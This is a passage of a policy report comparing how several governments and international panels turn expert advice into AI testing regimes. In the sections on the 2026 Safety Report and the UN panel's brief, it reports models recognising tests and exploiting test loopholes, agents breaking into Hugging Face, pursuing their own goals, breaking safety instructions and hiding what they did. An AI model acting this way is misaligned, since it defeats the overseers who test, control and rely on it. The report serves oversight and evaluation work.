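The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, at first opposed any delay and insisted that the standards must be ready (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). But in November 2025, the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

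The National Law Review reported that the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties for AI used in hiring, credit and similar areas now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties for frontier models.

Industry had lobbied hard for more time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Their best argument was that, without standards, a company could spend heavily on tests and then find that regulators wanted different ones. Large companies can hire lawyers to reduce that risk, but small ones may leave the market.

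More than 100 civil society groups campaigned against the Omnibus, which also weakened other digital laws. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 won't have the protection the Act had promised by then. The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time, and it may encourage others to expect a second one. Companies that benefit from a later deadline send experts to the committees that write the standards, so they have less reason to hurry.

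By the summer of 2026 some delay was probably sensible, since companies had no listed standards to follow. But the standards were always optional, and companies had known the main requirements since 2024, so they could have started on risk management and record-keeping without the standards.

The Commission first proposed that the new start dates depend on when the standards were finished, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

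Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using them, a duty that also begins in December 2027. Uuk reports that the Commission's template for these assessments is unfinished too, with a draft open for comments until January 15, 2027.

### Advice without a legal trigger

The Commission gets other scientific advice on AI that has no special legal effect. Its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the seven scientists who replaced the single chief adviser, published an opinion in April 2024 on helping researchers use AI. It recommended a European institute to give researchers computing power and data, and the Commission launched a pilot along these lines in November 2025. The opinion did not propose safety tests for frontier models.

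In November 2026, a separate ethics group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which covers governing AI for safety, security and human agency. Like the panel, the group can take up a subject on its own initiative.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, runs the panel's secretariat together with the AI Office, and its scientists have analysed what the harmonised standards need to contain. Its staff work for the Commission, so they can help with enforcement every day, but they are not outside experts.

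| Form of advice | Who can start it | What the Commission has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |
| The panel's questions and opinions | The panel or the AI Office | No decision required |
| Opinion of the Chief Scientific Advisors | Usually the Commission | No decision required |
| Opinion of the ethics group | The Commission or the group | No decision required |

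A legal trigger is most useful when officials would rather not act. If the Commission feared a trade dispute with Washington, it could quietly ignore a critical opinion about an American model, but it would have to make a formal decision on an alert. It could still decide to do nothing, and if the alert stayed confidential, the public might never find out.

An alert must also concern a particular model and give the relevant facts. AISI's letter to Andy Burnham would not have qualified because it was about AI in general. Burnham still quoted it to MPs the next day, although no law required him to respond.

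## How do India, China, Australia and Japan organise advice and testing?

China is the only one of these four countries where expert advice has led to a numerical test that AI services need to pass in practice. Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, at least 90% of the chatbot's sampled answers should contain nothing from a long list of prohibited or harmful content. India, Australia and Japan have published plenty of advice about testing, but developers there mostly choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing. India began moving towards an AI law in mid-2026, although by early December it had not published the consultation paper that was meant to come first.

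### India's science adviser and the 2025 guidelines

India has had a Principal Scientific Adviser since 1999, whose office advises the prime minister and cabinet. Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist, was the adviser who shaped India's AI policy.

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI, chaired by the adviser. The group created a subcommittee on governance, whose draft report drew more than 2,500 public comments in 2025. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) then appointed a new committee to write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras who had also served on the subcommittee, chaired the new committee. Several other members were officials from MeitY or from the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that pays for computing power and helps Indian companies build their own models.

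The result was MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which Sood formally unveiled on November 5, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). So the science adviser's group began the work and presented the guidelines to the public, but a ministry committee decided the content.

The guidelines are based on seven principles, or "sutras", which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. The best known, "Innovation over Restraint", is that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

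Read literally, this applies only when two policies protect people equally well, in which case India should choose the one that leaves more room for innovation. It doesn't help with the harder choice between a safer policy and one that is better for business. The government has since dropped this condition in its publicity. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a February summary by the Press Information Bureau, lists as a key takeaway that the guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint.

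Elsewhere in the document, the committee advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. It also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the police can already prosecute someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person.

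The committee did find gaps in the law. It wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that reads medical scans. But most of the laws it relied on apply after someone has done something wrong. A court can punish someone for using a model to attack a hospital, but no law on the committee's list required the developer to check beforehand whether the model could help with such an attack.

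### What India asks developers to test

Nearly all of the testing in the guidelines is voluntary. The committee suggested that companies:

- publish transparency reports, which could include the results of red-teaming
- have auditors or standards bodies confirm their results
- report harmful incidents to a national database, without the threat of penalties
- monitor and test AI systems regularly, especially in critical sectors

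The government could reward companies that take part with access to regulatory sandboxes, official certificates, technical help or investment. MeitY's committee expected some of the voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, but it didn't say which ones and set no tasks or thresholds.

India also has some voluntary standards. Independent Directors Databank (2026), in its summary of Indian AI governance, lists the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage AI but does not require a model to reach any particular score. A 2023 fairness standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre is closer to a test. A company chooses measures of bias and thresholds, then checks its system against them, though this would not detect whether a model can hack.

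The committee did warn that advanced AI agents might communicate through covert protocols or escape human control. It mainly recommended human oversight of critical decisions and, where machines act too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. Both could limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, but a government would still need tests to know which models were likely to misbehave.

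### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The guidelines assign that testing to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, part of the IndiaAI Mission. The institute is meant to evaluate AI systems, draft standards and testing methods, advise regulators, and represent India among the world's safety institutes. It can work as a hub-and-spoke network, with a central secretariat and much of the work done elsewhere. The guidelines don't give it the right to obtain models from developers.

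Accounts differ on how established India's AI Safety Institute is. MeitY called it "recently established" in November 2025. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau's summary listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend setting up. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* treated it as still to be created. The institute probably exists as a research programme, but not yet as a laboratory that tests frontier models the way Britain's AISI does.

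India also has a shortage of its own benchmarks, as Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out that month, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). This is a problem in a country with so many languages. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Tamil, and a foreign test set would be unlikely to catch that. Foreign tests for discrimination may not cover caste either.

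### The "techno-legal" white paper

On January 23, 2026, the science adviser's office published a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. Its main argument is that traditional "command-and-control" laws are too slow and limited for AI, so developers should build legal requirements into the technology itself.

Suppose several hospitals want to share patient records to train a diagnostic model. Under an ordinary privacy law, a regulator might find out months later that someone had used records without permission. A techno-legal system stores each patient's consent as a digital token. The training software checks for the token before opening a record, and can't load the record if the patient refused. It also keeps a log auditors can inspect.

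India already uses consent tokens for sharing financial data, and the November guidelines discuss extending them to AI training. MeitY's committee cautioned that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that controls on training data do little about what people do with the finished model.

The second drawback limits how much the approach can do about frontier risks. A program can check a precise rule, such as "use only records with consent", but "do not help criminals" is much harder to turn into code. A model trained entirely on licensed text could still be very good at breaking into hospital networks.

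The white paper combines built-in rules with other measures. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes automated checks and audit trails that apply from data collection onwards. NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that the science adviser's office also wanted the safety institute to evaluate and test AI systems, and a national database to record safety failures. Like the guidelines, the paper encouraged industry to regulate itself and offered incentives for good practice.

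### The committees India set up in 2026

The November guidelines proposed a small AI Governance Group, chaired by the science adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries. In January, the white paper still had the adviser as chair, according to Public TV (2026).

In April the Indian government created the AI Governance and Economic Group. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, called it India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group. The government's science adviser and chief economic adviser are among its ordinary members.

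A minister can get other departments to act more easily than an adviser can, so the change may have made the group more effective. But Vaishnaw's ministry is also responsible for promoting AI. Under the original plan, someone without that responsibility would have led the discussion when safety and adoption conflicted.

The government also set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee that the guidelines had recommended. It advises the new group on policy, regulation and international negotiations (News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026)). The ministry's most senior civil servant chairs the committee, according to CADE's *India establishes expert committee to inform AI governance framework*. Its members include professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar and industry representatives; they follow global AI developments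 and look for gaps in regulation, among other tasks (Tech Observer (2026)).

The expert committee could recommend a testing standard, but it doesn't test models. The IT ministry now runs the committee, chairs the group it advises, and oversees the mission that contains the safety institute.

### India's turn towards an AI law

The committee had rejected a separate AI law only "given the current assessment of risks", and the government's assessment changed within months. In early July 2026, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

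The US government's actions were apparently one reason. Two weeks later, Krishnan said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). The US government had restricted two Anthropic models the month before. Krishnan wanted guardrails that AI platforms "must follow" but that would not stifle innovation.

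On October 8, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point". He expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, and repeated that India needed a "techno-legal solution" (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Later that month he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

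The paper did not appear on time, and on December 6 the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). Such developments are a good reason to reconsider the contents, but they are unlikely to stop, so the ministry will eventually have to publish without knowing what the next models can do.

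It is too early to say whether the law would make any test compulsory. If industry keeps the main responsibility, as Vaishnaw suggested, developers might be required to test their models but free to choose how.

India has been quicker to write binding rules about online content. Since February 2026, platforms have had to remove deepfakes and other AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. Officials can enforce that rule by checking the content and when it was removed, without measuring what a model can do.

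### China's expert committees and TC260

China separates general advice on AI from the writing of technical standards. In 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee published eight principles that year, including safety and controllability, and followed them with an ethics code in 2021. Both documents are guidance and contain no tests.

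China's tests come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, usually called TC260. It belongs to the national standards administration and brings together officials, researchers and companies. Its most important document on AI is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard supplements the existing law by giving the regulator criteria to measure against.

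The drafters included Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies know how to test models, but they also helped set the score that their own products have to reach.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the document is not binding by itself. Its force comes from China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, binding regulations that require companies to complete a security assessment and register any public AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard supports that registration. As with the EU's harmonised standards, a company could in theory use another method, but few would risk it.

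### How the Chinese test works

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and revealing trade secrets
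- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two problems in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers and answers that are no help to the user

Testers put three sets of questions to the model.

| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
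| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

For the general questions, people check the answers to one sample of at least 1,000, and software checks another. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable. On the refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of 300 permitted ones.

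The 90% requirement is in the main text. The question set sizes and refusal rates come from an appendix labelled "for reference", so they carry less weight. The main text only requires a model to refuse obviously extreme or harmful requests and to answer everything else.

A company could pass the first two tests by training its model to refuse any question that mentions politics. That model would fail the third, because the questions that a model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass all three, a model has to talk about politics in a way the authorities accept.

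Political content also gets a large share of the general questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and whoever builds the set can decide how to divide the rest. Testers have to update the questions at least once a month, which makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers.

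The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy". A later manual check covers at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

### What the Chinese score leaves out

The general test pools all 31 risks into one score, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. Suppose a set has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. If the model gave a discriminatory answer to all 25 but answered everything else acceptably, it would score 97.5%. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but testers would need more questions on the rarer risks.

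Companies can also affect the score through their choice of questions. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but doesn't fix their wording or difficulty. A polite request for a racist joke and a skilled attempt to trick the model into telling one could both count as questions about ethnic discrimination. Two companies that each score 93% may therefore have passed tests of very different difficulty. The authorities could address this by testing models with their own questions, and the standard is written for regulators and outside testers as well as companies.

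A larger omission is that the test measures only what a model says. Its 31 risks don't include a separate measure of how well a model can hack, make biological weapons or evade human control. A Chinese model might score 95% and still be able to break into 30 of the 40 practice networks in the earlier cyber test example. Political censorship, consumer protection and safety share one heading partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

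In an introduction to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every important update, which is expensive for a company that releases one every few weeks.

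China covers frontier risks separately in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 helped publish in September 2025. The framework discusses loss of human control and the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests grading AI risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. But it is guidance and has no question bank or passing score for these dangers. China has therefore measured politically unacceptable answers far more precisely than dangerous abilities, at least in its public standards.

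The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and laboratories that represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. The country has no single state testing institute like AISI.

### Australia's proposed guardrails

In Australia, advice from the country's top scientist led to a proposal for compulsory testing, which the government later abandoned.

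In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Australian ministers wanted a quick summary of what generative AI might do. Australia's Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, oversaw a Rapid Response Information Report, which a group of academics completed in March. It set out the opportunities and risks over the following decade and described what other countries were doing, but it did not specify a test for AI models.

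The government published it in June 2023 with a discussion paper on regulation. After a public consultation, ministers concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm before AI systems were in use, and appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on new rules.

In September 2024, Australia's industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which consisted of ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI. The fourth is to test a system before deploying it and monitor it afterwards. Each organisation sets its own acceptance criteria, so a bank and a hospital could use the same model and require very different results from it.

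The other document proposed ten compulsory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most advanced general-purpose models. Nine were almost the same as the voluntary ones. The department replaced the tenth voluntary guardrail, on consulting the people affected, with a "conformity assessment" to show that the developer had met the other nine. The proposal would have made the advice on testing a legal duty, although someone would still have had to define the tests.

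In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposed mandatory guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. In October, the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance built around six practices. MeitY's survey of other countries' policies, published in November, still described the guardrails proposal as under discussion. In the National AI Plan of December 2, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead of legislating the guardrails.

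A week before the plan came out, the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, with about A$30 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. Its job is to test advanced AI systems, track new risks and advise ministers and regulators. At about the same time, the government dropped its proposal to make developers meet a standard.

That order is defensible, because a government that can't yet test frontier models would find it hard to write good requirements or check whether companies meet them. But like Britain's AISI, the institute needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can tell a regulator, but the regulator can act only if an existing law covers the problem.

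### Japan's councils and the AI Promotion Act

Japan's main science advisory body, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, has unusually direct access to political leaders. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and the prime minister chairs it. Ministers sit on it alongside outside scientists and business leaders. Its members are partly advising themselves, because the council also sets the direction of national research policy.

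Much of the detailed advice on AI came from a separate group, the AI Strategy Council. The government created it in May 2023, led by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. With a study group on AI regulation, the council recommended a law that would rely mostly on existing legislation and voluntary action by companies.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act has no fines for those that don't. A survey by MeitY, India's IT ministry, describes Japan's approach as non-binding guidelines, voluntary compliance and international cooperation.

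Japan's law is weaker than the EU's, but unlike a policy paper, it gives officials a legal basis for asking questions. Large Japanese companies are often reluctant to ignore official guidance, even when they are free to. A foreign developer with few staff in Japan may feel less pressure to follow it.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government-backed agency for information technology. Its main publication on testing, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (September 2024), lists ten things to check in systems built on large language models, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness.

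Testers of a hospital chatbot might ask it how to commit a crime, to see whether it refuses. They could also check whether it reveals one patient's details to another, and whether it still answers correctly when a question contains spelling mistakes. The guide encourages companies to repeat such checks during development and after release. A companion guide explains how to organise red-teaming.

The guide's main users are the companies that develop or provide the systems. They choose the exact questions and decide which results are good enough. This lets them adapt the guide to a hospital, a bank or a school, but a company can follow it closely and still release a chatbot that fails one test in five.

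### Where advice became a test

| Country | Main source of advice | Document on testing | Who sets the passing score? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Science adviser's office, IT ministry's expert committees | 2025 guidelines; voluntary fairness standard | The company | No |
| China | TC260 | GB/T 45654-2025 | The standard | In practice, for public services that must register |
| Australia | Chief Scientist, temporary expert group | 2024 voluntary standard, now shorter guidance | The company | No, after the government dropped its proposal |
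| Japan | AI Strategy Council | 2024 evaluation guide | The company | No |

The seniority of scientific advisers made little difference to whether their advice became a required test. The prime minister chairs Japan's main science council, and India's scientific adviser led the group that started the country's AI guidelines, but neither country requires AI systems to reach a particular score. Advice from China's TC260, a much less prominent body, became a test because the regulator already had to decide which services to register and needed a way to judge them.

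Australia came closest to following, with a compulsory assessment on paper but no law to base it on. India could still go further if its planned law requires testing and the safety institute has Indian benchmarks ready by then.

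## What do international scientific panels contribute?

International scientific panels review the published evidence on AI risk and give every government the same account of it. The International AI Safety Report and a 40-member panel that the United Nations appointed in February 2026 are the two most relevant to testing. Neither tests models. National testing institutes have their own network, which runs joint exercises to find out why testers can get different results from the same model.

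By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any of these bodies had caused a government to change a test. So far, they have mainly contributed a frank account of how unreliable current tests are.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The UK AISI, which shares the secretariat with Bengio's research institute in Montreal, has said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

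Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as can the EU, the UN and the OECD. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice shows that governments chose people with very different backgrounds. Canada chose its chief science adviser, and Britain chose the chief scientific adviser of its technology ministry. India chose Balaraman Ravindran, who also chaired the committee behind its AI guidelines. Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States chose a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

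The nominees give technical feedback, but a team of about 30 writers decides what the report says. The drafts go through three stages:

1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
2. A combined draft goes to the nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers consider the comments and use the ones they think appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

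Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. A developer can therefore point out a mistake about its own model or argue for softer wording, but it can't force a change, and governments have no veto either.

The UK government's rules for the first edition required reports to be "neutral on policy issues" and to make no recommendations. This probably made it easier for countries as far apart as China and the United States to take part, since their nominees didn't have to defend or oppose any particular law. The rules also left value judgements to politicians.

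Neutrality makes the report less useful to an official who has to write a testing standard. The 2026 edition lists, in alphabetical order, 14 ways to analyse risk, including red-teaming, audits and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The official can learn what each method does but not which one to require, how many tries to allow or where to set the threshold.

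### What the 2026 edition concluded about tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. More models could tell a test from real use, and more of them exploited loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

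They also found that computer scientists can't yet give a robust, numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harm, as older safety-critical industries often have to do. When testers find nothing wrong, the risk may still be high, especially if they had little time or limited access to the model.

These findings weaken the case for relying on a passing score alone, but the tests still had some value. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Another company could treat the same uncertain result as permission to release its model, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check such a decision beforehand. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but there were no standardised external audits of whether they followed them.

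The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and some of it soon became outdated. The report said that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after it came out, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's much longer simulated network attack in some of its attempts.

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why Bengio's team started publishing shorter updates in 2025. The team published two before the second edition came out in 2026. That edition has apparently had no update, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after its release.

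### Which governments backed it

Governments don't formally adopt the Safety Report, and according to its disclaimer, it may not represent their views. They show support by nominating an adviser and agreeing to be listed in it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries did so, including Britain, China, India and Japan, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN.

The United States is the only country on the July 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department didn't explain the decision, so it isn't clear whether the officials objected to the contents or were pulling back from international agreements.

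The American decision probably changed little in the report's text, because the writers didn't need any government's approval and many of them work at American universities. It could matter more for how governments use the report. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", according to the UK government's text of the statement. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, and if it doesn't accept the shared assessment, other countries will find it harder to align their tests with American ones.

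The report also has no permanent secretariat. In 2025 the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a suitable international one, and AISI was still the secretariat for the 2026 edition.

### The UN panel and the American objection

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

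The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the 40 members. He said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had independently reviewed. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Two are from the United States, and others are from countries including Iran, Russia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

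The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments. On February 12, 2026, the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected that the panel's mandate went too far.

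Eight days later, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control". The panel only assesses research and has no control over anyone, so his objection makes more sense if the US government expects the Global Dialogue to turn the panel's findings into rules.

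Developing countries had more reason to welcome the panel, because few of them can test frontier models themselves. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of these countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The *Preliminary Report* covers much more than the Safety Report, including the economy, human rights, farming and child safety.

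Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The Safety Report reached a similar conclusion in February. Bengio leads both efforts, and they draw on much of the same research, so governments should not treat their conclusions as fully independent.

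Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the models, and that governments may copy this omission into their policies. He points out that the panel's own report blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The definition could matter if a government used it in a law that requires testing, because the law has to name who must run the test, although a separate clause can do that however the law defines AI.

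The panel's second publication, a September 21 brief on the Hugging Face break-in, put more blame on developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

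In February, the Safety Report said that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In September, the UN panel said that the three conditions for it had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions. The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI's agents could meet the second definition for a few days without meeting the first. A government that wants to test for loss of control will have to decide which definition to use.

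The brief also has implications for testing. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it." Such a test would measure how well an agent can hack, but also check whether it can get out of its test environment and whether anyone would notice. Neither China's chatbot test nor the American cyber benchmark is designed to cover this.

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio urged the UN Security Council to act. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". A scientist is free to say this, but a government that dislikes the message could use the speech to question whether the assessments he leads are neutral.

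The panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish more briefs in the meantime, which should help it keep up with events better than a yearly report would.

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is more directly involved in testing. Institutes and government offices from ten members launched it in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. Its founding statement (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The list does not include China or India.

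In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", a word the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The joint exercises had been about measurement from the start, so the new name describes them fairly well.

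| Exercise | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot test of one model | Britain, Singapore, United States |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Britain, Japan, Singapore |
| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Several members, each running part of the tests |

The second exercise had nine participants. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea alongside the three leaders. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not among them.

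The testers tried two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects, including privacy, violent crime and jailbreaks. Another AI model then graded the answers, and people graded them too.

The safeguards worked better for some languages and kinds of harm than for others. The grading also varied in reliability, and the AI grader and human reviewers sometimes disagreed. For instance, a model might begin an answer in Telugu with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. A grader that looked mainly at the opening would wrongly record the answer as safe.

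If two institutes get different scores for a model, the cause may be the translation or the grading rather than the model's behaviour. The participants concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders, and checks on the prompts they give to AI graders. These conclusions are useful for any country that tests in several languages. India, which has that problem on a large scale, didn't take part.

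UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the third exercise moved on to agents, with the same nine participants. Agents are harder to compare because their results can also depend on which tools they have and how long they may work. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. This gave the Office's staff some practice about a year before the Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier models.

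The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces the document. The document is guidance, so members don't have to follow it.

### Whether any national test has changed

No government has publicly said it changed a test's tasks, number of tries or threshold because of the Safety Report, the UN panel or the network. Some may have done so quietly. AISI and the AI Office have both taken part in the joint exercises, and their staff would have had little reason to announce a better grading prompt. The American benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't see what influenced it.

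The clearest links are through people. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. His work on the Safety Report may well have shaped his views on the Code, but he was also an obvious choice for both jobs. Ravindran's two roles did not lead to compulsory tests in India. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised evaluations and "dangerous capability thresholds" in a foreword to the 2026 edition, but the country has not adopted any such threshold.

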